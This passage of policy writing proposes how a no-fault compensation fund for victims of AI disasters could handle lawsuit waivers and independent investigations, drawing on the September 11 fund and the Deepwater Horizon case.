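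The VCF's requirement that people give up their lawsuits to receive awards worked worst during the shortage in 2019, when the fund cut those awards by 50 or 70 percent. An AI law should require victims to give up only the part of a claim that the fund pays. If the fund paid 62.5 percent of a claim, it would take over that part of the claim against the developer. The victim would keep the other 37.5 percent, which a developer with money left would still owe unless a cap had removed it.

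Some victims want a public finding of fault as much as money, but a no-fault fund doesn't provide one, and a lawsuit might not either. Fewer than 100 families sued over the September 11 deaths instead of using the original fund, and the last of them settled in 2011 without a trial. The Deepwater Horizon judgment did explain in detail who had done what, but it came more than four years after the spill.

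A legislature could meet this need separately by ordering an independent investigation after every disaster that opens the fund. The investigators would need the power to demand a developer's test results and internal messages, and they would have to publish their findings. Claimants could take advance payments for medical bills and living costs while they wait for the report, and then decide whether to give up their claims against the developer.
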